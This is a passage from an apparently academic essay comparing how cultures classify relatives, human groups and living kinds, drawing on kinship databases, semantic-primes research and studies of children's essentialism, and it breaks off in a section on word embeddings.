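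One reply comes from the design of Kinbank, the largest database of kin terms. Passmore, Barth and colleagues (2023) use the grid as a standard that doesn't depend on any one language, though they accept that its descriptions can be clumsy. For example, the Kayardild of Australia have a word, *kularrint*, that simply means "opposite-sex sibling", but on the grid it becomes "a man's sister or a woman's brother". With the clumsier description, researchers can compare the word with English, which has no such category.

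This is a good defence of using the grid to record which relatives each kin term covers. Researchers can record whom people call "father" even if those people think a man becomes a father by feeding a child. But the grid cannot show that they think of kinship as genealogy. It also has no position for someone who counts as a brother because the same woman breastfed him, and a blank in the database may mean either that people don't count someone as kin or that nobody recorded the word. So the fact that researchers can fit every language onto the grid is not evidence that every people would have come up with it themselves.

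### How many systems there are

Kinbank contains 210,903 kin terms from 1,229 languages, roughly 15 per cent of known languages. Its core list has 115 kin types, 27 of them relatives by marriage. It mainly records the terms people use to refer to relatives, not to address them, because people may politely address someone by a kin term that doesn't literally apply. English speakers, for example, may call an unrelated older man "uncle".

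Languages use only a tiny share of the possible systems for naming relatives. Passmore and Jordan (2020), in *No universals in the cultural evolution of kinship terminology*, give 10,480,142,147 possible ways to label siblings, cousins, parents and parents' siblings, which is the number of ways to sort 16 things into groups. Traditional theory recognized about six main types.

The contrast comes mostly from the large number of possible systems, so it is weaker evidence of agreement among languages than it seems. Even if each of the world's 6,000 or more languages had a unique system, together they would use only about one in a million of the possibilities. The share also depends on how many relatives we count. With only three women, the standard types use four of the five possible partitions.

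Sibling terms provide a fairer test. Sorting siblings by their sex, the speaker's sex and relative age gives eight kin types, and there are 4,140 possible systems for grouping these types under terms. In 1967 Sara Nerlove and Kimball Romney found only 23 of these systems in 245 languages, and 15 of them accounted for 95.5 per cent of the sample. If each language's system were random, we would expect about 238 different ones. The languages therefore agree far more than chance would predict, although Kinbank's larger sample has since raised the number of known systems to 116.

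The six types have not held up well. They are based on the assumption that a language uses the same pattern across generations, so that one with a Hawaiian pattern for parents and aunts also has a Hawaiian pattern for siblings and cousins. Passmore and colleagues (2021) checked this in 571 languages by assigning each generation to one of the four patterns in the table. Only 52.7 per cent of the languages had the same pattern in both generations, and 14 of the 16 possible combinations occurred.

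The team then used a computer to group 306 languages by their words for siblings and cousins, without giving it the traditional types. This produced nine clusters. Three resembled the English type, two the Hawaiian and one the Latin, and the other three separated cross-cousins from parallel cousins. Another 51 languages fitted no cluster. The traditional types therefore reflect some real patterns, but they hide a great deal of variation. *The global recurrence and variability of kinship terminology structure*, which analyses 1,156 terminologies from Kinbank, also finds that six types are too few. The languages in some of its categories have identical systems, while those in others share only a single feature.

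Hallam, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Structure Emerges During the Generalisation of Kin Terms to New Referents*, dispute the conclusion that the generations are only loosely connected. They point out that a system can be consistent without being one of the traditional types. Suppose a language has one word, "funcle", for fathers and uncles, but separate words for brothers and male cousins. Someone who knows only that a boy's father is a funcle can't tell which word to use for the boy. If brothers and male cousins are equally common, the uncertainty is one bit. It disappears if the language instead uses one word, "brousin", for both.

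Hallam and colleagues measured this uncertainty both from parents to children and from children to parents for 731 systems. They compared each system with 1,000 versions in which they had shuffled the terms for siblings and cousins. In 77 per cent of the languages, the real terms predicted each other significantly better than the shuffled ones did.

This is strong evidence that kinship systems are orderly, but it doesn't show that they are alike. The Latin and Hawaiian patterns are both highly predictable, yet the Latin pattern distinguishes nearly all relatives and the Hawaiian pattern hardly any. In an experiment by the same team, 37 people saw artificial terms for parents, aunts and uncles and chose terms for those relatives' children. They tended to choose predictable systems, though they sometimes chose less predictable ones to distinguish males from females. All were native English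 speakers, so they may have learned the preference from English.

### Do marriage and residence explain the terms?

Kin terms may differ simply because societies organize family life differently, in which case the variation would be poor evidence about minds.

Anthropologists have long proposed that marriage and residence customs help explain how languages group relatives. Some societies encourage people to marry a cross-cousin but forbid marriage to a parallel cousin, so it would make sense for their languages to have separate words for the two, as Iroquois systems do. Where married couples live with the husband's or the wife's relatives, children grow up among some aunts and uncles and not others, which could also affect which relatives they group together.

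Passmore and Jordan tested 18 theories of this kind on 176 societies from the Austronesian, Bantu and Uto-Aztecan language families. Earlier researchers had often just counted how many societies had both a certain social rule and a certain type of terminology. This can mislead, because ten societies that inherited both from one ancestor are not ten independent cases. Passmore and Jordan instead used family trees of the languages to test, for each theory, whether the history of the terms and the social rule was better explained by the two changing independently or by changes in one depending on the other.

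The researchers derived 29 specific hypotheses from the theories and tested each one separately in every language family where they had data, making 57 tests in total. Only 19 tests supported a link. Two theories had support in two of the families, and none had support in all three. The theory about cousin marriage was one of the more successful. A preference for marrying cross-cousins was associated with Iroquois terms in the Austronesian and Bantu families, but the Uto-Aztecan societies with Iroquois terms never practised cross-cousin marriage.

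Even the Bantu result looks uncertain. In 2023 the Kinbank team tested a closely related link, between cross-cousin marriage and terms that group a father's brother with the father but keep a mother's brother separate. They found no evidence of it in Bantu languages.

*Pama–Nyungan grandparent systems change with grandchildren* (Sheard, Bowern and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for grandparents. English usually has two terms for them, the Australian language Alyawarr has four, and Hawaiian has words that can refer to any of them. The team studied 134 related Australian languages and inferred that their common ancestor had four terms. Later changes in the terms showed some link with changes in the words for grandchildren, but no link with where couples lived or whether people had to marry outside their language group.

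These studies suggest that social rules explain only part of the variation, but they don't establish how much remains unexplained. Passmore and Jordan attribute some of their weak results to the coarseness of the six types. Lozi, spoken in Zambia, and Tongan both count as Hawaiian, but Lozi distinguishes cousins by their sex, while Tongan distinguishes them by whether they are of the same sex as the speaker. The records of social life are coarse too. A note that a society permits cousin marriage leaves out much of what a child learns by growing up there.

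History explains some of what the rules don't. Passmore and Jordan found that related languages tend to have similar kinship systems in all three language families. People mostly learn kin terms from their parents and may keep using them long after the original reason for them is gone.

### Simplicity and informativeness

In 2012 the cognitive scientists Charles Kemp and Terry Regier proposed that so few systems occur because a good system should be simple enough to learn but still let a listener work out which relative the speaker means. A single word for all relatives would be simple but nearly useless, while having a separate word for each would make a language precise but hard to learn.

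Complexity here means the smallest number of rules needed to define all of a language's kinship terms from basic concepts such as "parent", "female" and "older". English needs 15 rules, while Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, needs 24. In Northern Paiute, a grandmother and her grandchild may use the same term for each other.

They measured informativeness by what the listener still doesn't know. If pᵢ is the probability that a speaker needs to mention relative i, and P is the total probability of all the relatives who share that relative's term, then

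communicative cost = sum over all relatives of pᵢ × log₂(P / pᵢ)

Ambiguity is measured here as the average number of extra bits needed to identify the relative. Suppose a speaker has an elder brother, a younger brother, an elder sister and a younger sister, and mentions them equally often. "My brother" or "my sister" leaves two possibilities, so English leaves one bit of ambiguity. The table compares several ways of naming the four. Each rule it counts combines two ideas, with "sibling", "male", "female", "elder" and "younger" taken as given.

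| System | Rules | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all siblings | 0 | 2 |
| English: brother, sister | 2 | 1 |
| Javanese: elder brother, elder sister, younger sibling | 4 | 0.5 |
| Japanese: a word for each | 6 | 0 |
| Invented: elder brother or younger sister; younger brother or elder sister | 8 | 1 |

The first four systems differ in how vague they are and how many rules they need, and none is better than another on both measures. The invented system is as vague as the English one but needs about four times as many rules, so speakers would have no reason to prefer it.

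Kemp and Regier applied the same reasoning to 487 real systems covering 56 relatives. Levinson reports that about 10⁵⁵ such systems are possible. Most of the real ones were close to the best available balance. When the researchers swapped parts of a real system, such as its patterns for grandparents and grandchildren, the result was usually worse.

Levinson doubted how much this meant. If existing systems largely descend from one another, shared history may explain their resemblance. Kemp (2026), in *Symmetry in category systems across languages*, partly answers this objection. He predicted that languages would tend to treat male like female and elder like younger, which would give their systems an even number of terms. Among 1,172 sibling systems from Kinbank, those with three terms, like the Javanese one, were less common than those with two or four. All six groups of relatives he examined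 favoured even numbers after he accounted for how the languages were related. The result is modest because the invented system in the table also has the required symmetry and an even number of terms.

### A challenge from information theory

*On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (Le, Lindeman and Alhama, 2025, revised 2026) questions two of Kemp and Regier's assumptions. Kemp and Regier used English and German texts to estimate how often people mention each relative, and applied those estimates to every language. They also assumed that listeners interpret each term as well as possible. Le and colleagues estimated separate frequencies for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese, and simulated millions of listeners who sometimes made mistakes.

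They also replaced the count of rules with a different measure of complexity, the amount of information a term carries about which relative the speaker means. Their central equation is

information lost = H − complexity + penalty for the listener's mistakes

where H is the uncertainty about the relative before the speaker says anything. In the sibling example, H is two bits. English terms carry one bit and lose one, so English is exactly on the optimal line if the listener makes no mistakes.

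But so is the invented system, which also carries one bit and loses one. Any partition of any set of relatives lies on this line when the listener is ideal, because whatever information the terms don't carry is lost. The four human languages did lie exactly on the line with ideal listeners, but this follows from the definition and isn't evidence about how those languages group relatives. The simulations are more useful for showing how mistakes reduce efficiency. Changing 1 or 2 per cent of listeners' decisions moved all four languages measurably away from the optimum.

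Kemp and Regier's finding depends on which concepts are treated as basic. English does better than the invented system only if "male" and "elder" are simple ideas and "elder brother or younger sister" is a complicated one. Kemp and Regier took their basic concepts from earlier studies of kinship, which is reasonable for human beings, but a mind with different basic concepts might find different systems simple. Their result therefore shows that human languages are efficient for people who find those concepts simple, not that any efficient mind would divide relatives in the same way.

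Le and colleagues also trained pairs of neural networks to communicate about a family tree. One network saw the tree and a target relative and sent a single symbol, and the other had to pick the target from six candidates. The networks had no human kin terms to copy, but they developed codes that came closer to the optimal line than the human languages did with listeners who erred 1 per cent of the time.

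This result isn't evidence that artificial minds arrive at human kinship categories, because a code can be close to the line no matter which relatives it groups together. The researchers also gave the networks each relative's sex and relative age, in a form designed to match Kemp and Regier's rules. A better test would have the networks learn these features themselves and then compare their groups with those in Kinbank.

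### Convention or convergence

Kemp and Regier's 487 kinship systems are a tiny share of those possible, which suggests convergence. But they include 410 different systems, and the most common occurs only six times, which suggests that each language follows its own convention. Some of this variety arises because the anthropologist George Murdock, who compiled the sample, avoided including closely related languages with similar systems. The systems also cover many relatives, so there are many places where two systems can differ, and a single difference makes them distinct.

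Languages build their kin terms from a short list of distinctions, mainly sex, generation, relative age, the side of the family, and whether a relative is in the direct line of descent. They differ in which distinctions they use and to which relatives they apply them. Pressures toward simplicity and informativeness help explain why the list is short and why strange combinations are rare, but, as Passmore and Jordan point out, they do not explain why languages differ at all.

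Kinship terms seem to change in similar ways in different languages. Latin and Old Russian both had separate terms for a father's brother and a mother's brother, and for their children. Italian and modern Russian have both moved to the English pattern. But the two languages are distantly related, and their speakers have lived under some of the same religious and economic influences, so they are weaker evidence than two independent cases would be.

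The convergence on a list of distinctions gives the argument from cultures only limited support. It fits the idea that minds draw on a common stock of useful abstractions, but premise 2 concerns the categories themselves, and these often cut across each other, which is the most awkward kind of disagreement for the premise. The differences are easy to learn, however. Anyone who knows a person's sex, age and genealogical links can apply *kakak*, "brother" or *kularrint* correctly after a one-line definition. An artificial system with that information could do the same, even if it would never have invented the categories. It would still have to learn separately what people in each place expect of an elder sibling or a mother's brother, because the grid records only who the relatives are.

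## How cultures classify human beings, social groups and character

Cultures might disagree about who is human, for example by counting jaguars as people or foreigners as less than human. They might also agree about who is human but sort people into different groups, or recognize the same groups but disagree about how much someone's group reveals about them.

Only some of these disagreements support the premise that social categories converge less than categories of living things. If half the world's languages had no word for human beings, that would strongly support the premise. But if two peoples both distinguish Muslims from Christians, they divide people in the same way, even if only one believes that children are born with a religion.

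### Words for "people" and "someone"

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has spent more than fifty years looking for word meanings that every language shares. *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages* (Goddard 2002) describes the method that she and Goddard use. They define words in simpler words until no simpler ones remain. To watch something, for example, is roughly to do something for some time because you want to see what happens. Words like "want", "see" and "do" seem impossible to define without going in circles, so Wierzbicka and Goddard treat their meanings as semantic primes, the basic units from which speakers build other meanings. Linguists then look for words with these meanings in other languages.

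Wierzbicka included "someone" among the 14 primes she proposed in 1972 and had added "people" by the early 1990s. In 1994 she and Goddard published studies of 16 languages, of which only French was European. Specialists in each language looked for 39 primes, including these two, and found words for almost all of them in almost all the languages. In a 2001 survey, *Lexico-semantic universals*, Goddard listed "someone" and "people" among about 40 relatively secure candidates for universal meanings, but he thought the sample of well-studied languages was too small for proof.

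Few meanings have exact equivalents across languages. Many languages lack one even for "go", "water" or "eat". Goddard's survey also reviewed 48 meanings that are not primes, and only 12 seemed to have much chance of being universal: "man", "woman", "child", "mother", "head", "eye", "ear", "nose", "hand", "day", "kill" and "make". *Universal units in the lexicon* (Goddard 2001) reviewed a shorter list of about 25 and kept only "man", "woman", "mother", "day" and "make".

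Several of these surviving words name kinds of people, which counts against the expectation that social categories vary most. However, a search for universal words favours things that exist everywhere. No word for trout could be universal, however clearly trout differ from other fish, because many societies have never seen one, whereas every society has mothers.

Deciding whether two words are equivalent also takes judgement. In Samoan, *fai* can mean either "say" or "do". Goddard counts these as two meanings because the subject takes a different grammatical form with each, which is good evidence from within the language. Other cases rest on weaker evidence. Two critics argued that Warlpiri, an Australian language, has no word for "part". Wierzbicka replies in *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later* that Warlpiri speakers can say that a body has many "things", and that "things" means "parts"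 in that sentence. She may be right, but researchers who accept a word as equivalent when it matches in only one kind of sentence will find more universals than they would with a stricter test.

Even in English, the word "person" does not clearly belong to just one of the two primes for human beings, "someone" and "people". Goddard notes that "this person" seems to mean the same as "this someone", but in "one person, many people", "person" is the singular of "people".

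Cultures that share a word also don't necessarily apply it to the same things. Goddard makes this point about "good", which seems to have an equivalent in every language even though cultures disagree about which things are good. The same is true of "someone". For example, a person who hears footsteps in the attic may conclude that someone is up there and that it is a ghost.

### Groups whose name means "people"

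Many groups, such as the Inuit, call themselves by a word that means "people". An outsider might infer that such a group regards only its own members as human. The abstract of a 1998 article by the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro describes a similar charge against the indigenous peoples of the Amazon, that they are ethnocentric and deny human attributes to members of other groups.

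The name alone is poor evidence for this. English speakers long used "man" for both human beings and adult males without concluding that women belonged to another species. A linguist could test whether a word has both a broad and a narrow meaning by looking for differences in how speakers use it, as Goddard did with the Samoan verb.

It is better to look at what people say about outsiders. In a definition quoted by Wierzbicka, the Warlpiri dictionary-maker Paddy Patrick Jangala explained that *pirlkiri*, a part of the body at the top of the shoulders, is something "we all have", "Aboriginal and White people". He evidently had a category that included both groups, but unlike his ancestors, he had lived alongside White Australians.

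People who insult outsiders as less than human may still classify them as human. Someone who calls an enemy a rat usually expects the enemy to understand threats, keep promises or plan revenge, which people don't expect of rats. Such insults are better evidence about how much people value outsiders than about where they draw the boundary of the human species.

### Jaguars that see themselves as people

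In Amazonia, the category of human may extend to animals and spirits. Viveiros de Castro's *Cosmological Deixis and Amerindian Perspectivism* examines ideas about how humans, animals and spirits see themselves and one another. *Cannibal metaphysics*, an essay on his work, gives the example of jaguars, which are thought to see themselves as humans, us as prey such as monkeys or peccaries (pig-like animals), and blood as manioc beer. In this view, every kind of being sees itself as human and other beings as animals or artefacts, and a shaman who takes on an animal's point of view can anticipate what it will do.

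People who believe that jaguars see themselves as human may still separate humans from jaguars as a zoologist does. A hunter could hardly follow this account without already distinguishing jaguars from people and blood from beer. In the story, the hunter and the jaguar have the same categories of human, prey and drink, but apply them to different things. "Human" behaves rather like "I" or "here", which refer to different things depending on who uses them. Linguists call this property deixis, the word in Viveiros de Castro's title.

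The Amazonian category that differs most from a zoologist's therefore seems closer to "someone" than to "human being". It includes any creature with its own point of view. Two cultures could agree on which animals have human bodies and still disagree about whether a jaguar is someone.

This is an anthropologist's interpretation of what many cosmologies have in common, not the result of a sorting task. It doesn't show how consistently hunters apply these ideas in everyday life, or whether children learn them at the same age that they learn to tell jaguars from people.

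### Whether human beings are animals

Whether people classify humans as animals is easier to test. The English word "animal" sometimes includes humans, but the Indonesian word *hewan* never does, and Indonesian has no single word for humans and animals together. Anggoro, Waxman and Medin asked in *Naming Practices and the Acquisition of Key Biological Concepts* whether this difference affects how children classify living things.

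Researchers showed children in Chicago and Jakarta a photograph of a human and asked whether they could call it an animal. Among the English speakers, 14 per cent of six-year-olds and 38 per cent of nine-year-olds said yes. The figures for the Indonesian speakers were 2 and 4 per cent.

In another experiment, children put cards into piles of "things that belong together", with no mention of animals. About 36 per cent of the English speakers put a human being in the same pile as other animals, compared with 5 per cent of the Indonesian speakers. Six-year-olds in both cities usually kept humans separate. By the age of nine, the English speakers tended to group humans with other animals, while the Indonesian speakers still kept humans separate.

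In a later study of reasoning, *Language and Experience Influence Children's Biological Induction*, Anggoro, Medin and Waxman told children that human beings have something called "sacra" inside them and asked which other things have it too. Six-year-old English speakers extended the property to other animals 46 per cent of the time, and Indonesian speakers 29 per cent. When the researchers said instead that a dog, a bird or a bee had the new property, the two groups gave similar answers. Nine-year-old English and Indonesian speakers did not differ reliably in either case.

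Chicago and Jakarta differ in more than language, so the researchers reduced the other differences by choosing urban schools with Western science curricula and families of similar relative income, most of them Christian. But English speakers' answers also vary. Anggoro and colleagues cite a 1982 survey in New Zealand, in which 40 per cent of five-year-olds and 74 per cent of children aged nine or ten agreed that a person is an animal. The older group's figure is nearly twice that for Chicago children of about the same age, so lessons or how the question is asked must also matter.

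Children in the two cities disagreed about the word but shared many beliefs about biology. By age six, many in both groups said that people, animals and plants all die and grow, and by nine the large majority did. *One animal among many?*, a review of research on children's understanding of biology, cites considerable evidence that even preschool children know that humans and other animals are born, grow and die, and need air, water and food.

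Even adults who know that humans are mammals can refuse to call them animals. According to *Language Defies Logic?* (2014), Indonesian adults accepted that humans are mammals and that mammals are animals but denied that humans are animals. Both languages have a word for exactly the set of human beings, and speakers disagree only about the larger category it belongs to. The villagers in southwest China likewise agreed about generics but disagreed about the broadest words.

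### Which groups children treat as natural

Most people can name many human groups, but they regard some as more natural than others. Psychologists use the term essentialism for the belief that members of a category share a hidden nature. Even four-year-olds believe this about cows and other animals.

*Childhood essentialism* (2025) explains that this habit of thought has good and bad effects. It leads children to look past misleading appearances for hidden structure, as scientists do, but it also leads people to treat categories such as "woman" and "Black" as deeply predictive of what individuals are like and can do.

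Pauker, Tai and Ansari (2020), in *Contextualizing the development of social essentialism*, distinguish five beliefs that researchers measure. A child may think there is a right and a wrong way to sort people, that nobody can have the properties of two groups at once, that members of a group are alike beneath the surface, that membership is permanent, or that membership causes members' typical traits. Children can hold one of these beliefs about a group without the others, so studies that measure different beliefs may appear to conflict.

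The best-known comparison within one country is Marjorie Rhodes and Susan Gelman's 2009 study of urban and rural communities in the United States. Children aged 5 and 7 in both kinds of community treated gender as a natural category. Among those aged 10 and 17, urban participants did so less often than rural ones.

In *Cross-cultural differences in children's beliefs about the objectivity of social categories* (2013), Diesendruck, Goldfein-Elbaz and colleagues compared 58 children in Israel with 51 in the United States, in two age groups of about five to six and nine to eleven. Children in both countries thought there was an objectively correct way to classify people by gender but that classification by occupation was flexible. Belief that the racial categories "Black" and "White" are natural declined with age in Israel but grew in the United States. Israeli children already saw the ethnic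 categories "Jew" and "Arab" as naturally distinct in kindergarten, while American children became more likely to do so with age.

Davoodi, Soley and colleagues compared a wider range of groups in *Essentialization of Social Categories Across Development in Two Cultures* (2019). They interviewed 74 children in Istanbul and 73 in Boston, aged 5 to 10. Each child saw pairs of drawn characters from different groups and answered five questions about each pair. For a Muslim and a Christian, for example, they were asked whether the characters' brains differ, whether their blood carries information about their religion, whether they were born with it, whether they can change it, and whether it comes from their surroundings. Children scored a point for each answer that treated the difference as natural, and half a point for "maybe".

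| Category | Pair in Istanbul | Pair in Boston | Istanbul score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Boy, girl | Boy, girl | 4.0 |
| Nationality | Turk, Macedonian | American, British | 3.4 |
| Religion | Muslim, Christian | Muslim, Christian | 3.0 |
| Wealth | Rich, poor | Rich, poor | 2.7 |
| Sport | Fans of rival football clubs | Fans of the Red Sox and the Yankees | 2.2 |

The scores are estimates from the study's regression for a child of average age, just under eight. The difference between religion and wealth was too small to be reliable. The order was nearly the same in Boston, where gender came first, followed by nationality and religion, which were about equal, and then wealth and sport.

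Davoodi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the countries for any of the five categories. This is surprising because the two cities have very different attitudes to gender. In a 2011 survey, 51 per cent of people in Istanbul agreed that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, compared with 7.5 per cent in New England. If children learned how natural a category is from such attitudes, Turkish children should have scored higher on gender.

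With about 75 children in each city, the study could have missed moderate differences, so this result doesn't prove that the children think alike. Both samples were also urban, and Rhodes and Gelman found differences between urban and rural areas within the United States. The shared ranking is more persuasive, and suggests that people in different societies may agree about which social categories are most like animal kinds.

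However, the researchers supplied the categories, so the experiment shows how children think about boys and girls or Turks and Macedonians once someone has drawn the distinction. It cannot show whether another society would draw the same distinction, or where that society would place a person with parents from both groups.

### Ethnic groups as species

In 2001 the anthropologist Francisco Gil-White proposed that people think of ethnic groups as if they were species. He built on the view, which Atran shares, that humans have an inborn system for reasoning about plants and animals. As Pauker and colleagues explain his account, this system can also respond to human groups that seem to be organized like species.

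Ethnic groups resemble species in some ways. Children usually belong to their parents' ethnic group, as kittens belong to their mother's species, and members of many groups mostly marry one another. Someone who reasoned about such a group as people usually reason about animals would expect its members to share a hidden nature and an adopted child to grow up like its birth parents.

If Gil-White is right, people everywhere could share a belief that has little basis in the groups themselves. Davoodi and colleagues note that beliefs about the natural basis of race are false but still affect how people behave. Agreement about birds is evidence of real gaps between species. Agreement that one's neighbours have a different inner nature might only be evidence of how human minds work, and a mind without that belief would not be missing a fact about the neighbours.

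Children also essentialize groups that are nothing like species, which is a difficulty for the proposal. Davoodi and colleagues cite studies in Chile and Israel in which even five-year-olds essentialized differences between rich and poor. An inborn system for biology would have to misfire very easily if it responded to wealth.

A second difficulty is that young children often ignore physical differences that should activate the system. Pauker and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Katherine Kinzler and Jocelyn Dautel, who asked American children whether an English-speaking White child would grow up to be a Black adult who spoke English or a White adult who spoke French. White children chose the English speaker at ages five and six, and did not choose the adult of the same race until nine or ten. Children from racial minorities chose by race earlier, possibly because their families talk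 about race more.

This result counts more against the idea that skin colour activates the system than against Gil-White's claim about ethnic groups, because language is often a better sign of ethnicity than skin colour. Davoodi and colleagues describe language and accent as "quasi-biological" markers. But people learn their language after birth, and a Turkish baby raised in Boston would grow up speaking English like the neighbours. If a learned trait can qualify as a biological marker, it is hard to think of a result that would count against the theory.

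Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, challenge a more basic assumption. They told 240 American children aged four to nine about an unfamiliar social group, using general statements of the form "Boys like blue". Some children heard about biological properties and others about cultural ones. All age groups concluded that the properties were not accidental, but the four- and five-year-olds attributed them to upbringing, while older children's explanations depended on the kind of property they had heard about.

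So children can believe that a group is real, and that membership helps predict what someone is like, without believing that its members share an inner nature. The experiment used an invented group and children from one country, so it doesn't show that children think this way about groups they have heard adults discuss for years. But it is strong evidence that children don't always assume a hidden nature when they learn of a new kind of person.

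Experience with real groups matters too. Davoodi and colleagues report that children in mixed Jewish and Arab schools in Israel held weaker essentialist beliefs about ethnicity than children in separate schools. Researchers found a similar effect for religion in Northern Ireland schools that taught Catholics and Protestants together. Families who choose mixed schools may already differ from other families, so the schools may not be the whole cause. In an experiment, however, four-year-olds were more likely to think that two invented groups differed by nature if the groups were competing.

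A defender of the inborn system could say that culture determines which groups activate it. Pauker and colleagues accept this possibility but prefer a simpler explanation, in which general habits of thought combine with what children see and hear around them. This explanation fits the evidence about race and ethnicity better. Gender is the strongest case for the biological account, because children essentialize it early and consistently, but it is also the social category most closely connected to a real biological division.

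### Roles and ranks

Roles vary most obviously in whether they exist at all. A society without castes, for example, has no Brahmins. None of the 12 meanings that survived Goddard's review names an occupation, a rank or an office, although "mother" is a role as well as a biological relation. He considered only 48 meanings, but the absence is unsurprising, because people have little use for a word for judges if nobody in their society does a judge's work.

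When a role exists in two societies, people in both may agree about what sort of category it is. Children in both Israel and the United States treated occupation as a flexible way to classify people. This suggests they understand that someone could reasonably group workers differently, but expect a single right answer about gender.

Inherited ranks are a less clear case because people's beliefs about them can depend on their own rank. Pauker and colleagues describe studies in India by Ramaswami Mahalingam, who used questions about brain transplants to test whether people thought caste was permanent. Among children aged seven and eight, both high-status Brahmins and low-status Dalits held relatively weak essentialist beliefs. Among adolescents and adults, Brahmins held stronger essentialist beliefs than Dalits. In Chile, children from wealthy families were likewise more inclined than poorer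 children to think that wealth is fixed.

The Brahmins and Dalits agreed that castes exist, and presumably about who belonged to which, but disagreed about whether membership was part of a person's nature. A survey that compared only the names and members of castes would have missed that disagreement.

### Character and feelings

Words for character are hard to compare because they usually combine a description with a judgement. Goddard argues that "good" is a prime with an equivalent in every language he and his colleagues checked, including *baik* in Malay, *palya* in Yankunytjatjara and *nyó* in Ewe. But "nice" and "kind" combine "good" with other ideas, and another language may combine "good" with different ones. Wierzbicka regards the English idea of fairness as specific to English-speaking cultures and objects to using it as a neutral standard in international discussions of ethics.

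If she is right, speakers of other languages can still object to one person taking more than their share. They may explain the objection in other terms, such as greed or a failure to respect an agreement. But their languages may not group those actions with cheating at cards and a referee's bias, as the English word "unfair" does.

Emotion words raise the same problem. Goddard defines envy in simple words that he expects to translate into any language. By his definition, an envious person feels something bad because they think that something good happened to someone else and not to them, that this is bad, and that they want such things to happen to them. Speakers of a language without a word for envy could express the whole idea in a few clauses, just as English speakers can say "elder sibling" for the Indonesian *kakak*. However, an observer can check someone's age more easily than what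 they think about a neighbour's good luck.

Linguists disagree about whether "feel", the most basic word in this definition, is universal. It has been on Wierzbicka's list since 1972, but Goddard did not include it among the 40 or so most secure universals in 2001. The linguist George van Driem argued in 2004 that Nepali has no equivalent, and Goddard published a reply in 2008. In 2017 Lillian Brise raised similar doubts about Igala, a language of Nigeria, in what Wierzbicka calls a careful study that has yet to receive a full published reply.

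The dispute is about whether Igala speakers have a general word that covers both emotions and bodily sensations, as in "I felt something bad". Lacking one wouldn't mean that they are never sad or can't recognize sadness in others. A language might have separate expressions for grief, fear and hunger without a word for what they have in common, much as Anindilyakwa speakers have names for many kinds of bird but no word for birds in general.

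## Whether living kinds still converge more when all domains are measured the same way

Researchers have usually measured cross-cultural agreement about living things and about relatives in different ways. For plants and animals, they take one folk category at a time and check whether it matches a scientific group at some chosen rank. For relatives, they compare whole systems and count two languages as different if they divide the relatives differently at any point. A whole system has many more places where a mismatch can occur than a single category, so living kinds might appear to converge more than kinship categories partly because the tests differ.

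### Four tests of birds and siblings

The table compares both domains on four tests. The underlying studies had other purposes, so the figures show how much the choice of test matters but are only weak evidence of the size of the real difference.

| Test | Bird names | Sibling terms |
|---|---|---|
| Single categories that match an outside standard | 71 to 88 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Chance that two whole systems are identical | About 1 in 40,000 | At least 6 in 100 |
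| Agreement about pairs of kinds, corrected for chance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Agreement about pairs of individuals, corrected for chance | 0.99 | 0.24 |

The bird percentages in the top row are Wilson and Kemp's results for three languages. The sibling figure comes from Awajún, for which Boster lists *kai* (a woman's sister), *yatsu* (a man's brother) and *uma* (a sibling of the opposite sex). A comparable standard for siblings would require that a term's meaning can be defined by fixing one or more of the relative's sex, the speaker's sex and which of the two is older. *Kai* and *yatsu* meet this standard, but *uma* doesn't, because it combines a man's sisters with a woman's brothers. Three words are too few for a reliable percentage, and all three would meet the standard if it also allowed "same sex" and "opposite sex".

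Sibling terms converge far more than bird names when we compare whole systems. If two peoples' bird names matched each other as well as Tlingit names match scientific groups (76 out of 86), and each category matched independently, the chance that all 86 did would be (76/86)⁸⁶, or about 1 in 40,000. In Nerlove and Romney's sample, 15 sibling systems covered 95.5 per cent of the languages. Even if those 15 were equally common, two languages drawn at random would share one about 6 per cent of the time. But this test favours small domains, and a sibling system has only eight types of sibling to classify.

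Comparing pairs makes the size of the domain matter less. Eight types of sibling make 28 pairs, such as a man's elder brother and a woman's younger sister. For each pair, we can ask whether a language uses one word or two. English and Awajún agree about 16 of the 28. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, so statisticians use a corrected score called the adjusted Rand index:

adjusted Rand index = (pairs agreed − pairs expected by chance) / (all pairs − pairs expected by chance)

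The score is 1 for identical systems and about 0 for random ones. Random categories of the same sizes would agree on about 14.86 pairs on average, so English and Awajún score only 0.09.

Birds do even worse on this test, which is absurd, because Mayr's hunters in New Guinea disagreed with ornithologists about just one of the 9,316 possible pairs of species. They had 136 names for 137 species. But anyone who put two species together at random would agree with the ornithologists just as closely, so the index is exactly 0. If we compare individual birds instead, with ten of each species, the hunters and the ornithologists would agree about nearly all the birds that belong together, and the index rises to 0.99. With ten siblings of each type, the index for English and Awajún rises only to 0.24.

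Comparing individuals seems the fairest of these tests, and it restores the gradient. Mayr's birds are an unusually good case, but the Tzeltal plant categories of 1966 would also score well, even though only 34 per cent of them matched a botanical species. They would score about 0.71 if each category that lumped species together covered two species, and about 0.42 if each covered four. Both figures assume that the Tzeltal divided each split species in two. However, English and Awajún are only one pair of languages, and any two languages with the same sibling system would score 1. English is also an unusual choice, since according to Boster only about 10 per cent of societies distinguish siblings by sex alone.

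Relatives are hard to treat as specimens because a kin term describes a relationship, not a kind of person. In 1964 Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade gave 116 high-school students sets of three kin terms and asked which was most different. The students tended to see "grandfather" and "grandson" as similar, since each is the other's counterpart. Boster points out that adding "my" changes the answer. Given "my grandfather", "my father" and "my grandson", most people pick the grandson as most different, because they picture two older men and a boy. So a sorting task with photographs of relatives would probably measure how old people look.

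### Comparing the company that words keep

Computers can apply one measure to many domains at once. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages using word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word based on the words that appear around it in a large body of text, here Wikipedia. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the numbers for "Tuesday" are close to those for "Thursday".

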